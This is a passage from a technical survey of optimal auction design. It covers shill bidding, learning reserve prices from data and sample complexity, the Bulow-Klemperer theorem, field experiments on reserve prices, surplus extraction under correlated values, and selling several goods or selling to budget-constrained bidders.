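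Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, extended this auction to bidders with different value distributions and to sales with several winners. Having several winners gives the seller new ways to cheat. For example, a seller with k identical units can announce k + 1 and have a fake bidder buy the extra one. Ganesh and Zhang proved that the deposits from earlier work still deter cheating if each bidder's virtual value rises at no less than some fixed positive rate, as it does for uniform values, and if all messages go through a public ledger. Their version with rising prices works for any distribution.

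The proof covers only matroids, a class of constraints on which bidders can win together. Ganesh and Zhang show that the two-round auction is not credible under any other constraint. Without the ledger, the seller could show bidders different lists of commitments, and sales with several winners would then need larger deposits. Bidders must therefore trust the ledger and the cryptography instead of the seller, and put up money in advance.

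### Bidders who do not exist

Fake bidders can also change how real ones behave. Zeng studies sales in which the number of buyers is random and nobody can check who is behind a bid, and cites an estimate that about 9% of bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions were fakes working for the seller or another participant.

In a first-price auction where the seller announces the number of bidders, people bid more when they think they face more rivals, so the seller can raise the price by adding a bidder who never wins. With values uniform between 0 and 100 and a reserve of 50, a bidder with value 80 bids 55.6 against one rival and 59.8 against two.

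In an all-pay auction that discloses the number of bidders, buyers can profit from fake bidders too. Adding a second rival lowers the bid of someone with value 80 from 44.5 to 38.3, because that bidder is now more likely to lose and still have to pay. A buyer can therefore register a second identity and bid nothing with it, so that a rival like this one bids less.

Zeng proved that, with regular values, no optimal auction that discloses the number of bidders can remove both the seller's and the buyers' incentive to use fake bidders. This test is demanding because it lets the seller learn the buyers' values before deciding how the fake bidders should bid. A second-price auction with the optimal reserve passes a weaker test, in which the seller knows only the distribution of values and submits fake bids through an honest auctioneer. A fake bid then works like a higher reserve, so the seller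 gains nothing from it because the reserve is already optimal.

If the seller conceals the number of bidders, a first-price auction passes the demanding test. The winner pays their own bid and the other bidders cannot see that fakes have joined, so fakes do not change what anyone pays. Zeng shows that it is essentially the only optimal auction that deters fakes on both sides and satisfies ex post participation. The corresponding direct mechanism is only BIC, since honest bidding is not a dominant strategy, but the auction has an advantage here that the second-price auction lacks. It is still vulnerable to leaked bids, so a Dutch auction that conceals the number of bidders is a natural candidate for a seller worried about both fakes and leaks.

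Google switched Ad Manager, its system for selling advertising space, from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019. Advertisers there typically do not learn how many others are bidding.

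## Estimating the value distribution and measuring the gain

The reserve price in each of these formats depends on the distribution of bidders' values. Myerson's model assumes the seller knows this distribution, but a real seller has to estimate it, usually from past bids, and will get it partly wrong.

### What a wrong distribution costs

Threshold payments keep bidders truthful and willing to participate even if the seller misjudges the distribution, but some other payment rules do not. Suppose the seller gives the object to the bidder with the higher of two reports and charges each bidder s²/200 for a report of s, win or lose. If values are uniform between 0 and 100, this rule satisfies BIC. If they are instead uniform between 0 and 200, a bidder with value 80 who reports s against an honest rival has an expected gain of 80 × s/200 − s²/200. This is 8 for a report of 40 but 0 for an honest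 report, so the bidder does better by underreporting.

The same mistake in a second-price auction changes no bids. The seller loses revenue only by choosing a bad reserve. In the running example, expected revenue with a reserve of r is

33.3 + r²/100 − r³/7500

| Seller believes values run up to | Reserve | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 40.8 |
| 100 (correct) | 50 | 41.7 |
| 140 | 70 | 36.6 |

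Small errors in the reserve cost little because revenue is flat near its peak. A reserve off by 5 reduces revenue by less than 0.3. Large errors cost more, especially when the reserve is too high. A reserve of 70 reduces revenue by 5.1, while a reserve of 30 reduces it by 2.9. With a reserve above 75, the seller earns less than with no reserve.

### From bids to values

If bidders in a second-price auction bid honestly, their bids equal their values, so the share of past bids at or above a price estimates how often a single buyer would accept it. The seller can then choose the price that would have earned the most if offered to each past bidder separately. For example, if ten past bids were 12, 25, 31, 44, 52, 58, 67, 71, 86 and 95, a price of 52 would have sold to six of the ten bidders and earned 31.2 per bidder, more than any other price. If the value distribution is regular, 52 can serve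 as the reserve for any number of bidders whose values follow that distribution. If values are uniform between 0 and 100, this reserve is nearly optimal, but a price of 52 would earn an average of only 25.0 from a new buyer, compared with 31.2 from the past bidders.

Sometimes the records contain only the prices paid. With two bidders and no reserve, the price exceeds z only when both values do, which happens with probability (1 − F(z))². If 9% of past prices were above 70, the seller can infer that 30% of values are above 70.

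A seller who already uses a reserve can't observe the values below it but can still calculate virtual values above it. Leaving out low types scales 1 − F(t) and f(t) by the same factor, so their ratio, the rent term, does not change. In the running example, a seller who has always used a reserve of 70 sees values spread evenly between 70 and 100. The virtual value at 70 is 70 − 30 = 40, which is positive, so the reserve is too high. To find out how far to lower it, the seller has to try lower reserves.

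Bids in a first-price auction are below values, so the seller has to work backwards from the assumption that people bid optimally. Let G(b) be the probability that a bidder's only rival bids less than b, and g(b) its density. A bidder with value v chooses b to maximise (v − b)G(b). Raising the bid slightly gains (v − b)g(b) per unit from extra wins and costs G(b), because the bidder pays more after every win. At the best bid, the two are equal, so

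v = b + G(b)/g(b)

Without a reserve, bids in the running example are uniform between 0 and 50. G(b)/g(b) then equals b, so a bid of 40 implies a value of 80. This calculation is more error-prone than reading values directly from second-price bids, because the seller must estimate the density of bids. A seller who overestimates the density at 40 by a fifth would infer a value of 73.3. The inferred values will also be wrong if bidders are risk-averse, collude, or bid less to lower future reserves.

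### Thin data at the top

Choosing the price that would have earned the most in past data can greatly reduce revenue when a few buyers have very high values. Suppose a buyer's value is 2,000 with probability 0.1% and otherwise 10. A price of 10 always earns 10, while a price of 2,000 earns 2 on average. In 100 observations, the seller has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one value of 2,000. With just one, the seller would estimate that a price of 2,000 sells 1% of the time and earns 20 on average. The seller would then raise the price to 2,000 and lose four-fifths of the expected revenue.

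The same problem affects a seller who runs Myerson's auction on the observed values as if they were the true distribution. Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, solve it by leaving out the highest observations. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, instead lower the whole estimated distribution. If a share q of m observations lies at or above some value, they reduce q by roughly its sampling error, √(q(1 − q)/m). In the example, a single value of 2,000 gives q = 0.01 and a sampling error of 0.00995, so the reduction cuts the estimated revenue at a price of 2,000 from 20 to 0.1. All the observations are at least 10, so at a price of 10, q = 1 and the sampling error is zero, and the seller correctly chooses 10.

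Guo and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate a density accurately at every point without further assumptions. Since the virtual value depends on the density, the seller cannot accurately learn every virtual value either. Their proof avoids this problem by using a property of optimal auctions called strong revenue monotonicity. If the seller designs the optimal auction for a distribution with lower values than the true one, the auction earns at least as much on the true distribution as it would on the assumed one. The seller can therefore safely base the design on an estimate that errs toward low values.

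### How many observations are enough

Suppose the seller wants to earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue, such as 99% when ε = 0.01. If any distribution is possible, no finite number of observations can guarantee this. Cole and Roughgarden give the example of a value that is M² with probability 1/M and otherwise zero. The best price, M², earns M on average. But when M is very large, the seller's data will almost certainly contain only zeros, so the seller has to guess M.

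Guarantees therefore require a limit on how heavy the upper tail can be. Regularity is one limit. A stricter one is a monotone hazard rate, which means f(t)/(1 − F(t)) never falls as t rises, so the rent term never rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy this condition.

*Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest bounds for a single buyer. It removes a logarithmic factor from earlier upper bounds, including one in *Making the Most of Your Samples* (2014). Guo and colleagues give the bounds for several bidders with different distributions.

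| Setting | Observations per bidder grow like | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, monotone hazard rate | 1/ε^1.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| One buyer, regular | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| n unlike bidders, monotone hazard rate | n/ε² | 100n | 10,000n |
| n unlike bidders, regular | n/ε³ | 1,000n | 1,000,000n |

The formulas leave out constant factors and, for several bidders, logarithmic ones, so the last two columns show how quickly the data requirement grows, not the actual number of observations needed. To halve the shortfall with one buyer, the seller needs about 2.8 times as much data under a monotone hazard rate and 8 times as much under regularity alone.

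Surprisingly, the seller needs more data per bidder as the number of bidders grows. Cole and Roughgarden were the first to prove this, and Guo and colleagues found the exact rate, up to logarithmic factors. In their hard cases, one bidder has a known value and wins by default. Each other bidder's value comes from one of two very similar distributions. These call for different decisions only in a certain range of values, where the seller should prefer that bidder to the default winner under one distribution but not the other. Each of these bidders has about a 1 in n chance of having a value in that range, so most observations are of little use. If bidders are alike, the seller can pool their data, and the number of observations needed depends only on ε.

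These guarantees are against the worst distribution for each amount of data. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, instead fix one distribution and study how the loss shrinks as data accumulate. For one buyer, if some finite price is optimal, the loss can shrink roughly as 1/√m with m observations. If values also lie on a discrete grid, such as whole cents, it can shrink almost exponentially. They also show that, even on such a grid, a seller who always chooses the price that did best in past data may never approach the optimal revenue, because data on the highest values can remain thin. If the seller considers only prices below log m, a cap that rises slowly with the amount of data, revenue approaches the optimum for every distribution.

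At the other extreme, even a single observation is very useful. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, presents a proof that a seller who charges one buyer a price equal to one randomly observed value earns at least half of the optimal revenue on average, if the distribution is regular. The probability that a buyer accepts such a price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so average revenue is the area under the revenue curve. Because the curve is concave, this area contains a triangle with a base of 1 and the height of the curve's peak. The peak is the optimal revenue, so the triangle's area is half of it. In the running example, the random price earns 16.7 on average and the best price earns 25.

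Sellers who post prices usually learn only whether a buyer accepted. Jin and colleagues prove that if the seller doesn't know the scale of values, no fixed number of these yes-or-no tests can guarantee a given share of the optimal revenue. One fully observed value is enough to fix the scale. After that, under a monotone hazard rate, the number of tests needed grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε^1.5 for full values. Under regularity, both numbers grow like 1/ε³. Under either condition, a seller with only a small fraction of the full values that would suffice without tests still needs about as many tests as a seller with one full value.

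### The value of one more bidder

A seller may be able to avoid this work by finding another bidder, because running an auction without a reserve requires no knowledge of the distribution. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that when bidders' values come from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the best possible auction with n bidders. They state the result for an ascending auction, which earns the same here. In the running example, three bidders without a reserve yield 50 on average, while two bidders with the best reserve yield 41.7.

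Hartline gives a short proof due to Kirkegaard, which compares auctions with n + 1 bidders that always sell the object. Revenue in these auctions is the winner's expected virtual value, minus whatever the lowest types keep. The bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value, so the second-price auction without a reserve is the best auction that always sells. The seller could instead run the optimal auction among the first n bidders and, if none of them wins, give the object to the remaining bidder for free. This auction also always sells, and it earns exactly the optimal revenue with n bidders, so the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least as much.

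The theorem also limits how much a reserve price can add to revenue when the number of bidders stays the same. Hartline shows that a second-price auction with no reserve earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue when n ≥ 2 bidders draw their values independently from the same regular distribution. With ten bidders, the seller earns at least 90% of the optimal revenue without collecting any data.

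Bulow and Klemperer assume that the extra bidder is serious, meaning that the bidder values the object at least as much as the seller does. Suppose the third bidder in the running example is serious only with probability p and otherwise does not want the object. Revenue is then 33.3 + 16.7p, so recruiting this bidder raises more than setting the best reserve only if p is more than one half. For a seller who starts with one bidder, Bulow and Klemperer calculate that p must be at least 0.75.

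The extra bidder must also resemble the others. With A (values up to 100) and B (values up to 200), the optimal auction earns 64.6. An auction without reserves earns 79.2 if the seller adds a second bidder like B, but only 58.3 if the added bidder is like A. *The Vickrey Auction with a Single Duplicate Bidder Approximates the Optimal Revenue* (2019) recounts Hartline and Roughgarden's result that, for unlike bidders with regular distributions, a second-price auction with a duplicate of every bidder earns at least half of the original optimum. In one of their two-bidder examples, it earns only three-quarters of the original optimum even with both bidders duplicated.

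Without regularity, the theorem can fail by a wide margin. Suppose that 90% of buyers have values between 0 and 1 and 10% have values between 99 and 100, spread evenly within each range. A seller with one buyer can charge 99 and earn 9.9 on average. An auction with two bidders and no reserve earns only 1.4 on average, because the bidders rarely both have high values. The theorem can also fail when values are correlated, because the seller may be able to use side bets to extract the bidders' entire surplus, and no ordinary auction with one more bidder can match that.

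A seller with k identical units and bidders who each want only one needs k extra bidders to get the same guarantee. *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (2026) shows that one extra bidder is enough for a seller who offers different items only as one bundle. If the items' values are independent and regular, a second-price auction of the bundle with two bidders earns at least as much as offering it to one bidder at the best price.

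Bulow and Klemperer applied their theorem to company takeovers. In 1993, Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom although it knew that QVC also wanted to bid. The agreement gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and $100 million if anyone else bought the company. The two boards argued that shutting out other bidders had allowed Paramount to negotiate a higher price. The theorem suggests that the extra bidder would have been worth more than the bargaining power. The Delaware courts sided with QVC.

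This argument takes the number of bidders as given, although preparing a bid can be expensive. In *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?* (2009), Bulow and Klemperer compare an auction with a sequential sale, in which potential buyers decide in turn whether to enter. The sequential sale is always more efficient, but early buyers can make high bids that deter later ones, which transfers surplus from the seller to the buyers. The auction attracts more entry and usually earns the seller more.

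### Reserve prices in the field

The best-known field experiment took place at Yahoo, which auctioned advertising positions next to its search results and charged advertisers per click. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) adapted Myerson's theory to these auctions and tested the resulting reserve prices on a large scale. According to Cole and Roughgarden, the value distributions used to set the reserves came directly from recent bids. Revenue rose substantially after Yahoo introduced the new reserves, as the theory predicts.

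Hana Choi and Carl Mela studied auctions for display advertising, in which websites sell ad space each time someone visits a page. In their experiments, the publisher varied the reserve deliberately, so changes in revenue could not simply reflect higher reserves on more valuable space. In *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets* (2018), they found that setting a reserve raised revenue by 32%. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, gives the gain as 35% over a reserve of zero.

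A gain of that size is plausible where competition is weak. In the running example, the best reserve adds 25% to revenue with two bidders but only 6% with three. Bidders' real values may not be uniform, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

Choi and Mela also found that advertisers raised their bids when the publisher raised the reserve, which a bidder in a single second-price auction has no reason to do. They explain that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions (times their advertisement is shown) to reach enough people, so an advertiser who loses some impressions to a higher reserve has to bid more for others. Choi and Mela built this constraint into a model of bidding and used it to calculate new reserves. Reserves that accounted for the constraint raised revenue by nine percentage points more than reserves that ignored it. In a final field experiment, revenue tended to be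 highest near the reserves that the model predicted.

That last experiment is a stricter test than a comparison with a zero reserve, because many reserves can beat zero without being optimal. It also supports a modified version of Myerson's theory, since the seller has to model links between auctions that his derivation leaves out. Such links can also distort the experiments. If advertisers respond to a high reserve in some auctions by bidding more in the comparison auctions, revenue rises there too and the measured gain is too small.

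Reserves that differ between bidders are harder still to test. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) distinguishes two ways to apply them. With lazy reserves, the seller picks the highest bidder and then checks that bidder's reserve. With eager reserves, the seller first removes everyone who bids below their own reserve. Suppose A has a reserve of 50 and bids 60, while B has a reserve of 100 and bids 80. Under lazy reserves, nobody wins, because B is the highest bidder but bids below B's reserve. Under eager reserves, A wins and pays 50. With these two reserve prices, the seller earns 62.5 on average under the eager version and 60.4 under the lazy one.

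Lazy reserves are easy to optimise and test because each bidder's reserve affects only that bidder's payments. With eager reserves, raising one bidder's reserve also lets other bidders win more often. Paes Leme and colleagues warn that simple randomised comparisons of eager reserves lead to wrong conclusions, and that finding the best eager reserves is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large set of bidders.

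Experiments like Yahoo's compare reserves within one auction format, so they cannot test Myerson's main claim that no feasible rule of any kind earns more than his optimal auction. The seller also never observes bidders' values, so higher revenue does not confirm that the bids were truthful or that the estimated distribution was right. A short experiment can overstate the lasting gain if high reserves eventually drive some advertisers away. Bulow and Klemperer's theorem implies that losing one serious bidder can cost the seller more than the best reserve adds.

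## Checking the assumptions: correlated values and several goods

Myerson's solution assumes independent values, a single object and bidders who can pay as much as the object is worth to them. If values are correlated, the seller can usually earn more than the revenue given by Myerson's formula. No general formula replaces it for several goods, and if bidders have limited budgets, it needs an extra term.

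### A side bet that captures the whole surplus

In an example from Myerson, an object is worth 10 or 100 to each of two bidders and nothing to the seller. Both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. Whatever their own value, bidders therefore see a two-thirds chance that the rival's value is the same. The seller announces these rules:

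| Reports | Who gets the object | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | Coin toss | Winner pays 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | The bidder who reports 100 | Winner pays 100, loser pays 30 |
| Both 10 | Coin toss | Winner receives 5, loser receives 15 |

The rules combine a sale with a bet. The seller sells the object to a bidder with the highest report, at a price equal to that report. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, paying 30 if the rival reports 100 and receiving 15 if the rival reports 10. When both report 10, the winner owes 10 for the object and receives 15 from the bet, so the seller pays the winner a net 5.

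A bidder whose value is 10 wins the bet two times in three, so the bet's expected value is 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 0. An honest bidder also gains nothing from the sale, because the price equals the bidder's value. Both types therefore expect zero gain and are just willing to take part.

If a bidder with value 100 reports 10, the rival's value is 10 with probability 1/3, and the liar then has a half chance of buying an object worth 100 for 10. That chance is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 90 = 15. But a bidder with value 100 loses the bet with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 30 = −15, and the lie gains nothing. The opposite lie is much worse, since a bidder with value 10 who reports 100 loses 75 on average.

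The seller collects 100 when both values are high and 130 when they differ, and pays out 20 when both are low. Each case has probability 1/3, so revenue averages 70. The higher of the two values also averages 70, so the seller takes the entire surplus.

Myerson calculated that a seller who may never pay bidders can earn at most 66⅔. The seller does this by selling only to a bidder with a value of 100, at a price of 100, and keeping the object when both values are low. Requiring ex post participation gives the same maximum here, because the seller then cannot charge a losing bidder, which rules out the bet.

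Myerson pointed out that this auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10. The seller then gives away the object and 20 in cash. Other optimal rules avoid this problem.

### When side bets work

The bet works because the two types have different beliefs about the rival. With independent values, every type of a bidder has the same beliefs about the others, so a bet that is fair to one type is fair to all. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can capture the full surplus. Under BIC and interim participation, with finitely many types, the condition, called convex independence, is that no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of the beliefs of that bidder's other types.

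Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019), in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*, give a short proof. Treat each type's beliefs as a point whose coordinates are probabilities. If the point for type t lies outside the convex hull of the other points, a plane separates it from them. The coefficients of the plane define a bet that costs type t nothing on average but costs every other type something. The seller charges type t its whole expected gain from the auction and adds the bet, multiplied by some number α. Type t does not mind how large α is. For another type s, the contract is unattractive once

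α > (gain of s − gain of t)/(average cost of the bet to s)

With finitely many types, the seller can choose an α large enough for all of them.

Convex independence fails if we add a third type to Myerson's example who thinks the rival's value is equally likely to be high or low, because these beliefs are the average of the other two types' beliefs. If a bet is fair to this middle type, its expected costs to the low and high types average to zero, so they cannot both expect to lose money on it. But when the rivals have at least as many combinations of types as the bidder has types, almost every assignment of beliefs satisfies convex independence.

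A seller who wants honesty to be a dominant strategy needs a stronger condition, linear independence of the beliefs. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) describes the resulting auction. The seller runs a second-price auction, then charges each bidder an extra amount that depends only on the others' bids. In Myerson's example, the second-price auction gives a bidder with value 100 an expected gain of 30 and a bidder with value 10 nothing. The seller can recover the 30 by charging each bidder 60 if the rival bids 100 and paying each bidder 30 if the rival bids 10. A bidder with value 100 then expects to pay an extra 2/3 × 60 − 1/3 × 30 = 30, and a bidder with value 10 expects to pay nothing extra. Revenue is again 70. The bad equilibrium also disappears, because a bidder with value 100 whose rival always bids 10 gains more by bidding honestly.

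Correlation can also remove the requirement that higher types win at least as often as lower ones. *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025) notes that if the correlation is rich enough, side bets can make almost any allocation rule incentive compatible.

The second source of information can be a prediction of the buyer's value instead of another bidder, as in a single-buyer example in *Randomly Wrong Signals*. If the buyer must report before seeing the prediction, the seller can bet with the buyer on it and come as close as desired to extracting the full surplus. With infinitely many types, near-full extraction may be the best possible. McAfee and Reny proved in 1992 that a version of convex independence lets the seller extract all but an arbitrarily small amount of the surplus, and Lopomo and colleagues found a case in which the seller cannot extract all of it even with infinitely many contracts.

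### Why sellers do not use these auctions

Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, reports Cremer's remark that he would not sell anything this way himself, and that the puzzle is to understand why. The usual explanation is the size of the bets. Suppose that in Myerson's example the chance that the two values match is 51% instead of two-thirds. A bidder must then accept a bet to pay 562 or receive 540, over an object worth at most 100, and the seller earns only 2.6 more than with a fixed price of 100. Cremer did not find this explanation sufficient, because sellers use first-price auctions even where correlation is high.

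Bidders who are risk-averse or short of money resist even moderate bets. If a bidder with value 10 can pay at most 10, the largest fair bet is to pay 10 or receive 5. This bet costs a high bidder who lies only 5 on average, so the seller can sell to low bidders only a third of the time and earns 67.8 instead of 70. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, recounts Robert's general result from 1991 that, with risk aversion or limited liability, the seller's profit changes continuously with the distribution of values. So when values are almost independent, bidders keep almost the same rents as they would if values were independent.

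Collusion is another threat, since each bidder's payment depends heavily on the others' reports. Two bidders with value 100 who agree to report 10 would together receive 20 instead of paying 100. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, showed for a public good and positively correlated types that preventing such agreements forces the designer to accept some inefficiency. The optimal outcome then approaches that of the independent case as correlation goes to zero, though the inefficiency vanishes as correlation becomes almost perfect.

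Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, replied that collusion usually costs the designer nothing when there are more than two agents. Their method makes the group bear the consequences of its own manipulation. Suppose a buyer needs a job done by one of two suppliers, with independent costs uniform between 0 and 1. A second-price auction costs the buyer 2/3 on average, but colluding suppliers could raise the price to 1. The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, who must pay the other supplier's bid to have the job done. The buyer then pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers agree on. With correlated types, the method typically allows full extraction if there are at least three agents and some further conditions hold. It also assumes that agents decide whether to participate before they form a cartel, so a cartel that could organise a boycott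 would be harder to defeat.

Neeman's own objection applies even if bidders are risk-neutral, have unlimited money and never collude. Full extraction requires that a person's beliefs reveal their value. His example is a public good that each of two people values at 0 or 1, with the same joint probabilities as in Myerson's auction. The designer can use bets to elicit people's beliefs at no cost, then infer their values from those beliefs. Neeman adds a type who does not value the good but has the beliefs of someone who does. The bets still reveal beliefs, but among people with those beliefs the values are independent, so some of them can keep a rent by pretending not to value the good. As the group grows, the chance that the group provides the good falls to zero.

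Whether such types are typical depends on the definition of typical. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, considered families of priors (joint distributions of types) that contain every mixture of their members. If beliefs fail to determine values under even one prior in the family, they also fail under its mixtures with the others, and full extraction is generically impossible. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, used a topological definition and found that priors allowing full extraction are generic. Both theorems are correct, so the dispute is about which definition better represents real uncertainty. Neeman's added type seems ordinary, since a person can dislike a painting and still expect others to want it.

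A related difficulty arises in ordinary auctions because bidders submit only bids. To extract the full surplus, the seller would need to offer different bets to two bidders who have the same value but different beliefs, yet these bidders submit the same bid in a second-price auction. Amarante proved that full extraction is no longer generic when payments depend on bids alone.

The seller doesn't always need to know the true distribution of values to extract the full surplus. Fu and colleagues suppose that the seller has a finite list of possible distributions, each satisfying the linear independence condition, and can observe some samples, each a set of values drawn from the true distribution. By making the bets depend on these samples as well as on the bids, the seller can extract the full surplus whichever distribution is true. If the distributions on the list are linearly independent,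 one sample is enough, even when it is far too little to identify the true distribution.

Errors about what bidders believe can be more damaging. If a bidder with value 10 puts the chance of a low rival at 0.6 instead of two-thirds, Myerson's bet has an expected loss of 3, so the bidder stays away. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) models a seller who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some set. Full extraction is still possible if the sets are small enough, but not if they are large. When the sets overlap enough, the seller can offer only a single contract, and under further conditions the best contract is a fixed charge. Zhou (2025) takes a similar approach to auctions in which the designer does not know bidders' beliefs about each other, judging each mechanism by its worst case.

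On balance, full extraction gives more reason to doubt interim participation than to doubt common knowledge of the prior. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) explains that requiring ex post participation generally prevents full extraction even if everyone knows the prior exactly. In an example from Fu and colleagues with almost independent values, the surplus grows without limit as the highest possible value rises, but dominant-strategy auctions that satisfy ex post participation earn no more than a fixed amount. Relaxing common knowledge has a weaker effect, because extraction is still possible when the seller lacks some information or there is slight uncertainty about bidders' beliefs. Fu and colleagues are suspicious of both interim participation and the assumption that bidders know the prior precisely.

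Neither assumption causes this trouble when values are independent, because Myerson's optimal auction already satisfies ex post participation. Requiring ex post participation everywhere would be too strict, because it would rule out entry fees and all-pay contests that people do join. A limit on how much bidders can lose is often more realistic.

### Selling several goods

Suppose one buyer values each of two goods at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability, and values the pair at the sum. A good priced at 1 always sells and a good priced at 2 sells half the time, so selling the goods separately earns an expected revenue of 1 per good, or 2 in total. If the seller offers only the pair, for 3, the buyer accepts unless both values are low. Expected revenue is then 3/4 × 3 = 2.25, the most any mechanism can earn.

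The virtual values for one good don't account for this gain. By the discrete formula, a buyer's value of 1 for a good has a virtual value of 1 − 1 × 0.5/0.5 = 0, so selling that good to that buyer should add nothing. Suppose the seller charges 2 for each good, then starts including the other good for buyers who value only one of them at 2. Half of all buyers are of these two types, and each gets an extra good worth 1, which creates 0.5 on average. A buyer who values both goods at 2 can now gain 1 by imitating either type, but can imitate only one at a time. The rent is therefore 1, not 2, and costs the seller 0.25 on average. The seller gains the remaining 0.25.

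With one good, the imitation that matters is each type posing as the next type down, so the seller can calculate rents before deciding who gets what. Types with two values have no such order. A buyer with values (2, 2) may want to imitate (2, 1), (1, 2) or both equally, depending on what the seller offers those two types. Several constraints can bind at once, and the seller must work out the virtual values and the allocation together.

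This can make lotteries optimal even with a single buyer and ordinary distributions. Let the first good be worth 1 or 2 and the second 1 or 3, again independently and with equal probability. The best fixed prices earn 2.5. The seller can earn 2.625 with two offers: both goods for 4, or the first good and a half chance of the second for 2.5. A buyer with values (2, 1) takes the lottery, and buyers who value the second good at 3 take the pair. The lottery brings in 0.5 more than selling the first good alone for 2. It doesn't raise any other buyer's rent, because a buyer with values (2, 3) already gains 1 from the pair and would gain the same from the lottery. That buyer would switch to the lottery if it offered a higher chance of the second good and its price rose to match.

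Exact solutions exist only for special cases. For two goods with independent values uniform between 0 and 100, Manelli and Vincent showed in 2006 that the seller should charge 66.7 for either good and 86.2 for both. This earns 54.9, compared with 50 from separate prices and 54.4 from selling only the bundle. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, to derive a general test for whether a mechanism is optimal. They also found that the optimal menu for two independent goods can contain infinitely many lotteries.

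Approximate results are more useful to a seller with many goods. Babaioff, Immorlica, Lucier and Weinberg proved in 2014 that if one buyer has independent values that add up, the seller can always earn at least a sixth of the optimum by either pricing every good separately or selling everything as one bundle, whichever earns more. This holds for any number of goods. A sixth is a worst-case guarantee, and simple prices do far better in the examples with two goods. The guarantee depends on independence. Hart and Nisan showed that when a buyer's values for two goods are correlated, any menu of limited size may earn only a tiny fraction of the optimum.

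The problem becomes easier if the seller controls what buyers learn. *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* (2025) studies a seller who can tell the buyer which product suits them best without revealing how much each is worth. Suppose the buyer wants only one of two products, each worth 1 or 2 as before. If the buyer is fully informed, the best uniform price is 2, which earns the seller 1.5 on average. If the buyer learns only which product is better, that product is worth 1.75 to them on average, so the seller can charge 1.75 for either one and capture the full surplus without lotteries or side bets. The paper proves that this works whenever the distribution of values treats all products alike, and also when values are negatively affiliated, a strong form of negative correlation. The result requires that buyers have no other way to learn their values before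 they pay.

### Buyers with limited budgets

Hard caps on spending, which the theorem of Berzack and colleagues excludes, change the optimal auction. Laffont and Robert solved the case in which all bidders have the same publicly known budget w in 1996. The highest type b makes the largest average payment, X(b), which must not exceed w. Let λ be the revenue per bidder that the seller would gain if the budget were one unit larger. Giving type t a better chance of winning raises the rents of higher types, which lowers X(b) and eases the budget constraint. The virtual value therefore gains a term λ/f(t):

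budget-adjusted virtual value = t − (1 − F(t) − λ)/f(t)

The adjustment makes low types more attractive to the seller and lowers the reserve price. Payments rise with the chance of winning until they reach the cap, so the seller pools the highest types and gives them all the same chance.

In the running example, with two values uniform between 0 and 100, suppose each bidder can spend at most 40. Then λ is 0.146, and the reserve falls from 50 to 50 × (1 − 0.146) = 42.7. Bidders with values above 61.8 each pay 40 and win with probability 0.81. The seller can run this as an all-pay auction with a minimum bid of 18.2, which earns 39.3, compared with 41.7 without budget limits. A second-price auction with a reserve of 40, the most anyone can pay, earns only 33.6 because the seller collects from the winner alone and can't draw on both bidders' budgets.

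If budgets are private, a type consists of two numbers, a value and a budget. As with two goods, types then no longer have a single order from lowest to highest. Pai and Vohra found in 2014 that the optimal auction may need to pool types in the middle as well as at the top, even when the value distribution is regular. They also showed that the seller never gains by subsidising bidders with small budgets.

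## Stating the constraints when bidders learn over time

In every auction so far, bidders knew what the object was worth to them before they reported anything. But buyers often commit before they know this. A traveller books a flight before finding out whether the trip will go ahead, and a firm leases equipment before it knows next year's orders. A seller facing such buyers has to give them a reason to report truthfully at several dates, but can also contract with them while they still know little.

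### Arriving and learning

A sale can be dynamic because new bidders or goods arrive, or because the same bidders learn more about their values. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) treat these two cases separately in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*.

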